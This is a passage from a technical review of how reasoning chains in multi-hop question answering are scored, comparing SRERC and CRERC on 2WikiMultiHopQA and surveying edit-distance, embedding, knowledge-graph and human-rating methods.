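(David Faurschou, younger, January 28, 1956), (Osita Chidoka, younger, 18 July 1971)

Both dates are right, but "younger" relates two people, not a person and a date. The chain also applies it to both men, though Faurschou is 15 years older. The chain about the two films likewise puts "older" next to the birth dates of both Urueta and Truffaut.

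Someone who has read the question can tell that these are birth dates, because no other dates would settle who is younger. A chain with the right people, the right dates and a recoverable meaning therefore deserves more than 0, but not full credit, because a chain should let people check the reasoning without reconstructing it. *π-CoT* avoids this problem by attaching a definition to each relation name, so that "birthplace" comes with the sentence pattern "The birthplace of X is Y". No sensible pattern could link "younger" to a date in this way.

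#### A false family tree

For Kerry Earnhardt's paternal grandfather, SRERC gave the right answer, Ralph Earnhardt, with this chain:

(Kerry Earnhardt, grandfather, Dale Earnhardt), (Dale Earnhardt, grandfather, Ralph Earnhardt)

Both triples are false. Wikipedia's *Kerry Earnhardt* describes Kerry as the eldest son of Dale Earnhardt. If the chain were true, Ralph would be Kerry's great-great-grandfather. The chain also conflicts with its own answer, since anyone who believed the first triple would conclude that the grandfather was Dale.

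No triple matches, so evidence F1 is 0, and the chain deserves it. CRERC returned "father" twice and scored 1.

SRERC got the right answer from the wrong relation because its Reader did not take the cue "grandfather" literally. If it had, it would have returned Ralph at the first step and then searched for Ralph's grandfather. Instead it returned Kerry's father, Dale, and then Dale's father, Ralph. Training probably explains this. If the Reader learned from sub-questions worded in SRERC's way, with the entities in the gold chains as their answers, then "grandfather" in a first sub-question would nearly always have been paired with a father. The two modules would in effect have used the word to mean "father". The printed chain accurately records what passed between them, but it misstates how the Earnhardts are related.

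#### No relation at all

The last of the 12 has no relation word. To find Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt's mother-in-law, a system must find her husband, Cornelius Vanderbilt II, and then his mother, Maria Louisa Kissam. SRERC found both, but its first triple has a marker where the relation should be. BERT puts this marker at the start of every input, and pointer networks often select it when no span in the text fits.

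BERT splits words at hyphens, so SRERC could copy "mother" out of "mother-in-law", and the triple with that relation matches the gold chain. Nothing in the question corresponds to "spouse", so the first triple lacks the relation between Alice and Cornelius. With one match between two chains of two triples each, the evidence F1 is 2/4, or 0.5, which seems about right for a chain with one correct triple and one incomplete one.

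### Does the missing label explain the low score?

Fu and colleagues found that seven student raters preferred SRERC's chains, and they attribute its low chain score to the dataset. They argue that the gold relations come from Wikidata and "may not appear in the text of question and context", while SRERC takes its relations from the question.

The wording of the question fits this explanation. All eight of SRERC's relations that match a gold label appear in the question. In the other 12 triples, the gold label does not appear in the question as a separate word or phrase. "Father" occurs inside "grandfather", but BERT treats "grandfather" as a single unit, so SRERC could not copy part of it.

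The part about the context is less relevant, because SRERC never copies relations from the paragraphs. The opening of Wikipedia's article on Kerry Earnhardt contains "father" as well as "eldest son". If the dataset's version is similar, the documents contained the right label, but SRERC had no way to use it. Copying wouldn't have solved every case, though. The same article gives Kerry's date of birth after the word "born", so a system that copied that word would still fail to match "date of birth".

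Fu and colleagues' explanation is also too broad, because it applies to false substitutes as well as accurate ones. A missing label explains why SRERC wrote something else, but the substitute can still be false. "Publication date" and "father" were both missing from their questions, and SRERC replaced one with an accurate phrase and the other with a false one.

CRERC's list of labels gave it an unfair advantage by supplying the exact wording that the metric requires, such as "publication date", when any sensible phrase would have expressed the relation. The list also let CRERC name relations that a question only implies. This second advantage is fair, because turning "grandfather" into "father" and "father", or "mother-in-law" into "spouse" and "mother", requires a system to work out the intermediate step, which is part of what a multi-hop question tests. A system can do this without Wikidata's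 list. For one question in the dataset, *π-CoT* reports notes that identify Theudebert I as Wisigard's spouse and then name his father. SRERC couldn't name implied relations because Fu and colleagues designed it only to copy.

### How much of the gap is unfair?

Across the eight cases, evidence F1 averages 0.94 for CRERC and 0.37 for SRERC. Counting harmless rewordings as matches would close about a third of this gap, and accepting "younger" and "older" as well would close about another third. Nearly all of the rest comes from the Earnhardt and Vanderbilt chains, where SRERC deserved to lose credit, and a small part comes from the extra triple about the two dates.

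The full development set would divide differently from the eight printed cases. Both versions score higher on these cases than they do overall, and none of the eight shows the Reader finding the wrong bridge entity, which is a common kind of failure. Inference questions are also overrepresented, making up two of the eight cases but only about 12% of the development set. The 12% figure follows from how the scores for the four question types average to the overall score.

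This share limits how much chains like the Earnhardt one can have lowered the score. CRERC's evidence F1 on inference questions was 46.03, so those questions contribute about 5.7 points to its overall 70.32. Even if SRERC had scored 0 on all of them, they would account for only about 5.7 points of the 44.65-point gap between the two versions, or about an eighth.

At least seven eighths of the gap therefore arose on the other three types of question. In the six printed cases of those types, SRERC's relations are reworded or misleading, but none is false. If these cases are typical, SRERC lost most of its points on chains with the right facts and a relation that was either acceptable or garbled. Comparison questions could matter most, since they contribute 22.6 points to CRERC's score and SRERC scored zero on both printed examples. How unfair SRERC's score of 25.67 is depends largely on whether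 it usually copied phrases like "came out" or words like "younger" on those questions, which Fu and colleagues do not report.

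## Do more gold chains or looser matching repair the score?

SRERC lost most of its points because each question had a single gold chain and its relations had to match that chain exactly. Researchers can relax either condition by collecting several gold chains for each question or by giving partial credit for near matches. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2020) did both.

Crowd workers answered HotpotQA questions, clicked on the sentences that supported their answers, and typed the facts as free-text triples. Of the 256 people who took a qualification test, 45 passed. Three of these workers wrote chains for each question, at 30 cents per chain. The dataset has 4,588 questions with three gold chains each. At the same rate, three chains for every development question in 2WikiMultiHopQA would cost about $11,300 in worker pay.

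### Aligning two chains

Let D be the system's chain and G one of the gold chains. The R4C script pairs each step in D with at most one step in G and gives every pair a similarity, a, between 0 and 1. Of all possible alignments, it uses the one with the highest total:

c(D, G) = max over alignments of Σ a(d, g)

It does this for each of the three gold chains and keeps the one with the highest c, called G*. With |D| and |G*| as the numbers of steps:

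- Precision = c / |D|
- Recall = c / |G*|
- F1 = 2c / (|D| + |G*|)

If a could only be 0 or 1, and there were only one gold chain, this would be evidence F1.

The similarity of two steps depends on s, the similarity of two phrases. Inoue and colleagues define three versions:

- Entity scorer: a = ½ [s(subjects) + s(objects)]
- Relation scorer: a = s(relations)
- Full scorer: a = ⅓ [s(subjects) + s(relations) + s(objects)]

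They base s on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one phrase into the other. The calculations below use a common way of adjusting for length:

s = 1 − distance / length of the longer phrase

SRERC's chain for the two Indian films shows the method at work. SRERC returned (Thayagam, came out, 1996) and (Aram + Aram = Kinnaram, came out, 1985), while the gold chain presumably has the same films and years with "publication date". Turning "came out" into "publication date" takes 12 edits, and the longer phrase has 16 characters, so s is 0.25. There are two ways to pair up all the steps:

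| Alignment | Similarity of each pair, full scorer | c |
|---|---|---|
| Each film with itself | (1 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Each film with the other | (0.18 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.31 | 0.62 |

The script picks the first, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Evidence F1 gave this chain 0.

In an example from the R4C paper, a system's three steps have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8 to their partners in a gold chain of five steps. These add up to c = 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.633, recall is 1.9/5 = 0.380 and F1 is 0.475. Like evidence F1, the formula ignores the order of the steps.

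### How much do extra references help?

Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write new chains for 100 questions, then scored those chains against one, two or three gold chains.

| Gold chains | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Full F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |

With one gold chain, competent people lost nearly 45 points on relations, even with partial credit for similar spelling. Adding two more gold chains recovered 14.5 points for relations and 8.0 for entities, which is consistent with people varying more in how they word relations than in how they name entities.

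The second gold chain added 9.8 points to relation F1 and the third added 4.7. If the gains kept halving, the score would level off at about 75, so hiring more writers alone would not bring human scores close to 100. One reason may be that the script compares a chain with one whole reference at a time, so a chain that shares its first relation with one writer's chain and its second with another's can't get full credit for both.

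Partial credit also raises the scores of simple methods. Inoue and colleagues tested a rule that takes the main verb of each supporting sentence and the phrase after it, without using the question. It had a full F1 of 55.4, only about 20 points below the human writers.

### What edit distance rewards

Similar spelling does not reliably indicate similar meaning. The table compares some relation labels from 2WikiMultiHopQA with words that a system might use instead. The first four substitutes come from SRERC.

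| System's relation | Gold relation | Similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| came out | publication date | 0.25 | Yes |
| nationality | country of citizenship | 0.18 | Yes, as the dataset uses it |
| die | date of death | 0.15 | Yes |
| grandfather | father | 0.55 | No |
| mother | father | 0.67 | No |
| date of death | date of birth | 0.77 | No |

All three false relations score at least twice as high as any of the true ones. The effect carries over to whole chains. SRERC's false family tree, in which Dale Earnhardt is Kerry's grandfather and Ralph is Dale's grandfather, gets a full F1 of 0.85, while its accurate chain about the two films gets 0.75. Evidence F1 gave both chains 0, but edit distance ranks the false one higher.

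Names have the same problem. Suppose a system traces the 7th Earl of Exeter to his father, the 6th Earl, and then names the 4th Earl as the 6th Earl's father. "John Cecil, 4th Earl of Exeter" differs from the correct name by one character in 30, so the chain scores 0.99. Evidence F1 would give it 0.5.

Inoue and colleagues call the full scorer a rough indication, and they designed it for phrases in ordinary English, not for Wikidata labels. But even "is in" and "is located in", which their workers used for the same relation, have a similarity of only 0.38. For rewordings like this, a second gold chain that uses the other phrase helps far more than edit distance does.

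### Matching by meaning

More recent scorers compare embeddings instead of spelling. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Answer*, use embeddings to score a plan, which is a chain written as sub-questions with an answer to each. Their method pairs the system's sub-questions with those in a gold plan, accepting a pair only if its similarity exceeds 0.7. It then calculates two scores:

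- Plan score = sum of the pairs' cosine similarities / number of gold sub-questions
- Step-answer score = sum of the pairs' answer F1 scores / number of gold sub-questions

The global score is the harmonic mean of the plan score and the step-answer score. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many campuses the institution that the Desert Studies Center belongs to has. The system's two sub-questions differ slightly in wording from the gold ones, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.82, so the plan score is 0.88. The system correctly names California State University but then answers 23 instead of the gold answer, 12, so the step-answer score is 0.5 and the global score is 0.64.

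The rewording lowers the score only slightly, as it should. But California State University did have 23 campuses for about two decades, so the gold answer is doubtful, and matching the questions better can't correct that. There is still only one gold plan per question, which Liu and colleagues generated with the language model GPT-4o. Both scores also divide by the number of gold steps, so an unnecessary step doesn't lower them, whether it is true or false. A separate structural score counts added and missing steps, but it is not part of the global score.

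Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, also score how the steps connect. They ask a model for a graph in which each node is a sub-question with its answer and evidence, and each link shows that one step needs another's result. They match nodes by embedding similarity, with a stricter threshold of 0.85. A gold link counts as recovered if both its nodes have matches in the system's graph and a path connects those matches in the right direction. Unlike evidence F1, this measure would penalize a chain with its steps in the wrong order.

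On the MuSiQue development set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96.0% of the gold steps and 89.0% of the links, while Llama-3.1-70B recovered 80.0% and 61.2%. The models' ranking depended on the measure. When Liu, Fu and Wu supplied the gold sub-questions, GPT-5 linked them almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.981. But its answers to them had an F1 of only 0.468, below Llama-3.1-70B's 0.625 and the 0.504 of Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model.

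They conclude that linking steps and answering them are separate abilities. Wording could be another reason. GPT-5 was the second best of nine models at citing the right paragraphs, so it could probably read the answers in them. But the answer score still counts shared words, so a model that writes a full phrase where the gold answer has one word would lose points even if it was right.

### When there are too many good explanations to list

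All of these methods assume that a good chain resembles one of the stored ones. Jansen and his co-workers had reason to doubt this, because their own models kept producing convincing explanations that scored badly. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), Jansen, Smith and colleagues measured the problem on WorldTree V2, a set of about 4,400 science exam questions. Each question has one gold explanation, with an average of six facts drawn from a knowledge base of about 9,000.

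One question asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation combines the facts that roots are part of a plant, that they inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation instead used the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases as deforestation does. The model's explanation is good, but its automatic score was zero because it shares no facts with the gold explanation.

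Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million judgments, so Jansen and colleagues used two language models to shortlist about 29 facts per question. Three experienced science teachers then produced 126,000 ratings, labeling facts as core, important, extra detail or irrelevant, with moderate agreement. They found 80,600 relevant facts that were missing from the gold explanations, or about 18 per question, including 43,600 that were core or important. They rated 98.5% of the facts in the gold explanations relevant.

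These ratings changed which model scored higher at ranking facts by relevance. When only the gold facts counted, RoBERTa beat TFR-BERT by 0.57 to 0.49. When all facts rated important or core counted, TFR-BERT led by 0.63 to 0.61. This reversal is not conclusive, because Jansen and colleagues had trained TFR-BERT on the teachers' ratings and RoBERTa only on the gold explanations.

Their manual check is stronger evidence. It covered 50 questions and three models whose explanations averaged eight facts. T5 writes facts as text, TFR-BERT returns the top eight facts from its ranking, and the Schema model fills in prepared patterns of related facts. Relevance is the share of facts in an explanation that bear on the question. For completeness, the automatic score required every important or core fact in the gold explanation, while the human judges assessed whether the facts led from question to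 answer without significant gaps.

| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schema | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Manual completeness was 23 to 36 points higher than automatic completeness, and at least twice as high for every model. The error differed between the three models, so researchers couldn't use the automatic score to compare them either. Schema's automatic completeness score was twice T5's, but human raters scored both at 0.44. On relevance, Schema was 21 points ahead of T5 in the automatic scores but 3 points behind in the human ratings.

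Fifty questions are too few to establish that T5 and Schema are equally good in general. But the automatic and manual scores are for the same explanations, so the choice of questions can't account for the disagreement between them. Some of the disagreement arises because the automatic score counted any fact outside the shortlist as irrelevant. The judges had to rate 327 such facts, about two per explanation.

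The teachers' ratings help judge relevance more than completeness, because completeness depends on which facts are combined. A question with 24 relevant facts has 134,596 possible sets of six, too many for anyone to check. Jansen and colleagues conclude that aligning chains or collecting more references is unlikely to work for long explanations.

Two-hop chains are more manageable, but even they can have several valid versions. Jansen and colleagues cite eQASC, a dataset for which crowd workers judged ten candidate two-fact explanations per question and found an average of 2.6 valid. The finding about model comparisons also applies to CRERC and SRERC, since the scoring error mainly affects SRERC.

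### Checking a chain against a knowledge graph

Another approach does without a gold chain and asks whether each step is a known fact. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, check a model's written reasoning against Freebase, a large knowledge base that, like Wikidata, consists of triples. Their method has five steps:

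1. Ask the model to answer in numbered sentences, one for each step.
2. Compare the embedding of each sentence with those of the triples and retrieve the ten closest.
3. Score each of the ten as (τ + ε_h + ε_t) / 3, where τ is the similarity of the embeddings and the two ε values show how fully the triple's subject and object appear in the sentence. Keep the triple with the highest score.
4. Mark the step as a factual error if that score is below 0.7.
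5. Check that each triple starts where the previous one ended and that the last one reaches the right answer.

A chain that passes is "faithful" in the paper's terms, which means only that the graph supports it and it leads to the answer.

The method handles free wording well. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Corfu is an island located in Greece, and the method matched this to a Freebase triple with the relation "location.country.administrative_divisions", a label that wouldn't appear in an ordinary sentence. The method can also find missing steps. When asked for the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado, ChatGPT stated twice that this country was Brazil and then correctly answered "Brazilian real", but the chain failed because it had no step about the current currency.

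Nguyen and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On the Complex WebQuestions dataset, ChatGPT scored 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for chains. On GrailQA, it scored 23.69 and 4.17. Vicuna, an open model, had one of the widest gaps, with 44.50 for answers and 15.92 for chains on Complex WebQuestions.

Nguyen and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models often reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning, but part of the gap may come from the graph. To keep it small, they built it from the subgraphs returned by the datasets' own gold queries rather than from all of Freebase. A sound chain that used other facts would have matched no triples. Their validation has the same weakness. The method agreed closely with two doctoral students who judged 100 of ChatGPT's responses, with F1 scores of about 90, but the students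 could see the gold paths and were instructed to reject any chain with a step that was not in them.

The method still depends on the names in the graph. ChatGPT wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. Freebase lists Easton, a town in Connecticut, but the step scored only 0.57 and counted as false. ChatGPT also wrote that Rihanna was raised in Barbados, while the gold path had the more specific Saint Michael Parish. This step passed because the graph happened to have a triple giving Rihanna's nationality as Barbados.

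The formula can pass a sentence about where someone was raised as a match for nationality, although the two are different relations. If a sentence contains both names in full, both ε values are 1. The total then reaches 0.7 as soon as τ reaches 0.1, so the relation hardly matters. The method can therefore accept almost any wording of a relation, but it can also accept a false relation. For example, the sentence "Kerry Earnhardt's grandfather is Dale Earnhardt" would very probably pass if the graph had a triple naming Dale as Kerry's father.

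Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They assume that the graph is complete and that each sentence expresses a single triple. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, replace free-text reasoning with a sequence of grounded entities that a pipeline can check against a knowledge graph. This should reduce guesswork about which fact a sentence expresses, although the check can still be no more reliable than the graph.

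### Notation and citations

A script has to find the triples in a model's output before it can compare them. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), six models received Wikidata triples in seven notations and had to quote the ones they used. The paper's "faithfulness" score is the share of quoted triples that match a supplied one, so it measures a kind of grounding.

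One of the notations was Cypher, a language for graph databases. It gives entities short codes such as "n0" and writes relations in capitals, as in "LOCATED_IN". Models copied this style when they quoted triples, but the script matched only ordinary names and gave these correct quotations no credit. Cypher scored 0.686, the lowest of the seven notations. After Canedo made the script translate the codes, the same model output scored 0.839, above at least two other notations.

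Extracting answers from the models' responses also caused problems. Canedo tried to measure how much accuracy models lose when a prompt restricts them to the supplied facts. That prompt also required a fixed answer format, while the alternative prompt allowed free text. The restriction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the scoring script included a backup rule for reading free text, but to raise it by 0.039 when the rule was removed. Both results were statistically significant, so Canedo reports that the effect can't be measured with this script, which had not been validated on either format. The Freebase method has a similar risk, because a response in the wrong layout lowers a model's recall however good its reasoning is.

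Some researchers avoid matching words by giving each piece of evidence a number. The model cites these numbers, and evidence recall is the share of the gold numbers that it cites. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on questions about legal contracts. Training taught the model to end its answers with something that looked like a citation. The share of answers with a citation in the required format rose from 51–54% to 86–89%, but evidence recall stayed below 3%.

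The low recall is less surprising given that the model had no contracts to consult in this test and could hardly have known the right numbers. But recall barely changed when Chen and colleagues added retrieved clauses to the prompt, and the share of answers with any citation fell to between 3% and 8%.

High recall would not be enough either, because a model could score 100% by citing every item. Chen and colleagues point out that recall does not measure whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and they recommend adding entailment checks (tests of whether one text follows from another) and human audits of citations.

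### What each repair would do for SRERC

The table shows the main repairs applied to two of SRERC's relations and to a chain that reaches the right answer through facts outside the gold chain.

| Repair | "Came out" for "publication date" | "Grandfather" for "father" | Sound route through other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gold chains, exact matching | Credit only if a writer chose the same phrase | No credit, rightly | Credit only if a writer took that route |
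| Edit distance | Relation scores 0.25 | Relation scores 0.55 | Little credit |
| Embeddings | Probably high similarity | May also have high similarity | Little credit |
| Knowledge graph check | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes if the graph has the facts |

More gold chains are the safest repair, because they add accepted wordings without accepting false ones. They are practical for two-hop questions but not for explanations of six or more facts. Embeddings handle rewording better than edit distance does, but they can score related words such as "father" and "grandfather" as similar even though the words aren't interchangeable, and researchers have to choose a threshold. A knowledge graph allows alternative routes, but it checks relations only weakly and produces false alarms wherever the graph is incomplete. All of these repairs would only by accident score a misleading phrase,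 such as "younger" next to a birth date, as between right and wrong.

More gold chains and looser matching also leave open whether the chain is faithful to the model's reasoning. Liu, Fu and Wu say they evaluate the graph as an output, not the model's hidden reasoning. Tao and colleagues come closer to assessing faithfulness by testing whether a correct answer depends on every intended step. Their approach scores answers, so it doesn't require matching relation labels. On 216 long-context questions, it widened the gap between the best and worst of 16 models from 13.9 to 59.2 points.

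## How do people score chains, and how should the task be set?

A person can tell, without a list of synonyms, that "came out" can stand for "publication date" and that "grandfather" can't stand for "father". Human rating is therefore the obvious alternative to matching, and Fu and colleagues used it in 2021 when SRERC scored badly on evidence F1. How informative a rating is depends on what the raters are asked to judge and what material they are given.

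### One score from seven students

Fu and colleagues drew 100 random questions of each of the four types, 400 in all, and collected the chain and final answer from both versions of their system, which gave 800 chains. Seven graduate students scored the chains from 1 to 5 on whether they believed that the model "faithfully demonstrated its reasoning process and got the correct answer".

| System | Evidence F1, development set | Students' average score |
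|---|---|---|
| CRERC | 70.32 | 4.03 ± 0.58 |
| SRERC | 25.67 | 4.22 ± 0.52 |

The students reversed the automatic ranking. Fu and colleagues guess that phrases taken from the question make the model's reasoning easier to see. They also warn that the raters' biases may have affected the result and plan to look for a more rigorous method.

Their account of the evaluation is one paragraph and a table with two rows. They do not report:

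- what each point on the scale meant, or what other instructions the students received
- whether the students knew which system had produced which chain
- the order of the chains, and whether the two chains for a question appeared together
- whether the students could see the paragraphs or the gold answer
- how far the students agreed with one another
- a significance test, or what the ± figures measure
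- separate scores for the four types of question

The last omission matters because inference questions made up a quarter of the sample, about twice their share of the development set, and SRERC's printed chains are worst on those questions. SRERC still scored highest overall. The students may have missed the false steps in those chains, or they may have marked those chains down but rated SRERC's other chains highly enough to compensate. Scores by question type would have helped show which happened.

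### Two questions in one score

Even with all those details, the score would be hard to interpret, because the students had to judge the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose a system has to say who is younger, Osita Chidoka or David Faurschou. It looks up both birth dates and returns this chain:

(Osita Chidoka, date of birth, 18 July 1971), (David Faurschou, date of birth, January 28, 1956)

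The system then compares the dates wrongly and answers "David Faurschou". Both steps are true and show what it looked up, but the answer is wrong.

SRERC's chain for the question of who Kerry Earnhardt's paternal grandfather was has the opposite fault. It gives the right answer, Ralph Earnhardt, but calls Dale Earnhardt Kerry's grandfather instead of his father.

A rater who gives equal weight to the reasoning and the answer could score both chains 3. A rater who takes the "and" in the question literally could give both a 1, since each fails one of the two conditions. A rater could also take "faithfully" to mean that the chain accurately records the process, and give the Earnhardt chain a 5 because SRERC's modules did pass the word "grandfather" between them.

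The averages don't show which of these readings the students used, because students who marked wrong answers down heavily could produce the same average as students who marked them down only slightly. On the development set, CRERC's answers were exactly right for about 72% of questions, weighting each question type equally. If the students' sample was similar and they gave a 5 to every chain with a right answer, their average of 4.03 means that the other chains averaged about 1.6. If they instead gave a 3 to every chain with a wrong answer, the chains with right answers averaged about 4.4.

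The difference between the two systems is a little easier to interpret. SRERC answered slightly fewer questions correctly than CRERC on the development set, so its higher score probably came from its chains.

The study in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) avoided the problem by setting two tasks. Four graduate students first judged whether 1,200 responses were correct, using the question and a reference answer. They then judged 600 responses with the relevant passages in place of the reference answer, marking each response as "fully", "partially" or "not at all" supported by the passages. The paper calls this support faithfulness.

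Scoring correctness and grounding separately helps when a response is correct but only partly grounded. For example, when asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 correctly named London but added Mullingar, which the supplied passage did not mention. A single score would have to average correctness and grounding.

### Whole chains or single steps

A single score for a chain also hides where a fault lies. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people judge 2,044 individual steps from 437 chains. Ten language models had written the chains for questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and two sets of logic problems. Raters marked a step "faithful" if the supplied text stated or implied it, and "unfaithful" otherwise. For each unfaithful step, they also picked an error category and wrote an explanation. They rated their confidence in every judgment from 1 to 5.

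One question asked for the main international airport in the city where Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The model correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. However, its first step relied on Bromma being a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages. The raters marked that step unfaithful and accepted the other two.

The raters accepted the third step, which repeats that the team is based in Stockholm, a conclusion the model had first reached with outside knowledge. They may have had a reason, since one passage calls another club the team's "Stockholm rival". Still, a rating task needs a rule for steps that build on an earlier error, and the simplest is to judge each step against the documents, independently of the earlier steps.

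Of the multi-hop chains with at least one unfaithful step, 51.6% still led to the right answer. This rate is not typical of the models, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three language models had disagreed.

Raters can divide a chain further by splitting each step into a premise and a conclusion, as three raters did in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles. One of their five categories, "Fortuitous Correctness", covers a flawed premise that happens to lead to a correct conclusion. The Earnhardt chain fits this category well if its two triples count as premises and "Ralph Earnhardt" as the conclusion.

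When raters judge steps one at a time, they can't mark a step that is missing. Chu and colleagues also found that a chain of supported steps can pursue the wrong target. Raters therefore also need questions about the whole chain. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), raters checked 800 chains of moral reasoning about images, using four yes-or-no questions about whether each chain was free of omissions, free of contradictions, free of invented details, and coherent. A chain had to pass all four. A failure on one of these questions at least shows what kind of fault the chain has, whereas an overall score of 3 out of 5 does not.

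### Naming the error

Yadav and colleagues went further and sorted the chains of six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into categories. They needed three attempts to find categories that their raters could apply consistently:

1. They started with four labels: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Raters could not reliably tell a concise chain from an underthought one, and "faulty" became a catch-all.
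2. They replaced these with ten categories based on the number of hops, but several overlapped. For example, invented facts early in a chain could fit more than one category.
3. They settled on seven categories and defined a hop as a move to a new document, so that going back to the same paragraph no longer counted.

Six of the seven final categories are based on how the number of hops in the model's chain compares with the number in the gold chain, and on whether the hops are correct or where irrelevant ones occur. The seventh is for misread questions. Raters separately marked whether the model used all the necessary documents and whether it overthought the problem. Agreement rose substantially over the three rounds.

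The six models answered 240 questions each. Yadav and colleagues kept 1,080 of the 1,440 responses, after removing questions whose answers were missing from the documents. The most persistent fault was overthinking, or taking more hops than necessary. On MuSiQue, the share of responses that raters marked as overthinking ranged from 36.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61.7% for a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A score from 1 to 5 would not have revealed this pattern.

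The categories still depend on a gold chain. If a model's chain is sound but includes one more document than the gold chain, the rater has to penalize the model for the extra hop.

SRERC's Earnhardt chain would fall under "partially correct hops", because it has the right number of hops but a wrong relation. In GRACE, the closest category is "confusion", which includes attributing a fact to the wrong person or reversing a relationship. Pham and colleagues derived their categories by clustering a language model's criticisms of about 30,000 steps, and one cluster of 338 was named "Genealogical Relationship Confusion".

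### Scores, pairs and rankings

A numerical scale works only if raters mean the same thing by a 3. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) compared such a scale with choices between pairs, using answers of about 250 words based on retrieved documents. Crowd workers chose between two answers to the same query on seven qualities, answering a plain question about each, such as which response "is easier to follow". Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs. In a smaller trial, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on a four-point scale with a label for every point, such as "somewhat detailed".

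Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for pairs and 0.21 for the scale. Both figures include a correction for unreliable workers; without it, alpha for pairs was only 0.19. The two trials also used different numbers of answers. Even so, the result is evidence against the 2021 design, which had a longer scale and no reported labels.

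Comparing chains in pairs doesn't always produce a clear preference. On about a fifth of the pairs, the workers reached no majority for most of the qualities. Three experts judged 30 of these difficult pairs and agreed little more than expected by chance, with an alpha of 0.03. In some pairs, the two chains are too similar to separate. For example, CRERC and SRERC returned identical chains for the question about Kévin Ledanois's father, so a comparison of the two systems must allow ties.

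The study also gives a reason to avoid asking for one overall judgment. The workers' choice of the better response overall had a rank correlation of 0.52 with their choice of which better answered the query, but only 0.37 with their choice of which was easier to follow. An overall score mixes such qualities without anyone having decided how much each should count.

With more than two systems, raters can rank the outputs. In *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023), three computer science students ranked explanations from three fact-checking systems separately for coverage, soundness and readability, with ties allowed. On soundness, the systems' average ranks were 1.07, 1.25 and 1.28, so most explanations must have shared first place. One student gave all three systems the same average. Ranks alone can't show whether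 the explanations in a three-way tie were all sound or all equally unsound.

Pairwise comparisons and rankings therefore suit judgments of clarity, which has no fixed standard. A yes-or-no question is better for judging whether a paragraph supports a triple, because that is a matter of fact.

### What raters should see

Raters can't judge grounding without the documents. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and consistency with sources because judging either would have required close comparison with the source texts. A rater who saw only SRERC's Earnhardt chain could notice that it conflicts with the answer but might not know which was wrong.

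It is less obvious how many documents to show raters. The 2023 study of correctness and grounding showed them only the relevant passages, which saves reading time, but a chain that drew on another paragraph would look unsupported. In GRACE, raters had the full set of documents, with a median of 1,562 words for multi-hop questions. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, that would mean showing all ten paragraphs.

The gold answer helps raters judge the final answer, but it distracts them while they are judging the steps. Pham and colleagues highlighted it on the screen where people judged the steps, so their raters could tell from the start whether a chain had reached the correct answer. It would be safer to show it only after raters have judged the steps. Wang and Shu took a similar precaution when they hid the logical formulas underlying their system's explanations, so that the formulas would not influence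 the students' view of the system's soundness.

Even if the system's answer is hidden from raters, they can usually see it in the last triple of a compositional or inference chain. Removing the systems' names would not fully disguise the systems either, because CRERC writes "date of birth" where SRERC writes "older".

### Who should rate, and with what training

Crowd workers are cheap. Gienapp and colleagues paid about $13.20 an hour, or roughly six cents per judgment. They accepted only native English speakers who had completed at least 500 tasks on the recruitment platform with an approval rate above 99%. They also rejected any questionnaire completed in less than ten minutes. Even after this screening, they had to drop the judgments from about a quarter of the workers to raise agreement to 0.41.

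Checking triples against ten paragraphs takes more care than choosing the clearer of two texts. Pham and colleagues used four graduates who knew about language models and trained them on the error categories. Two of them labeled each chain independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements after talking to both.

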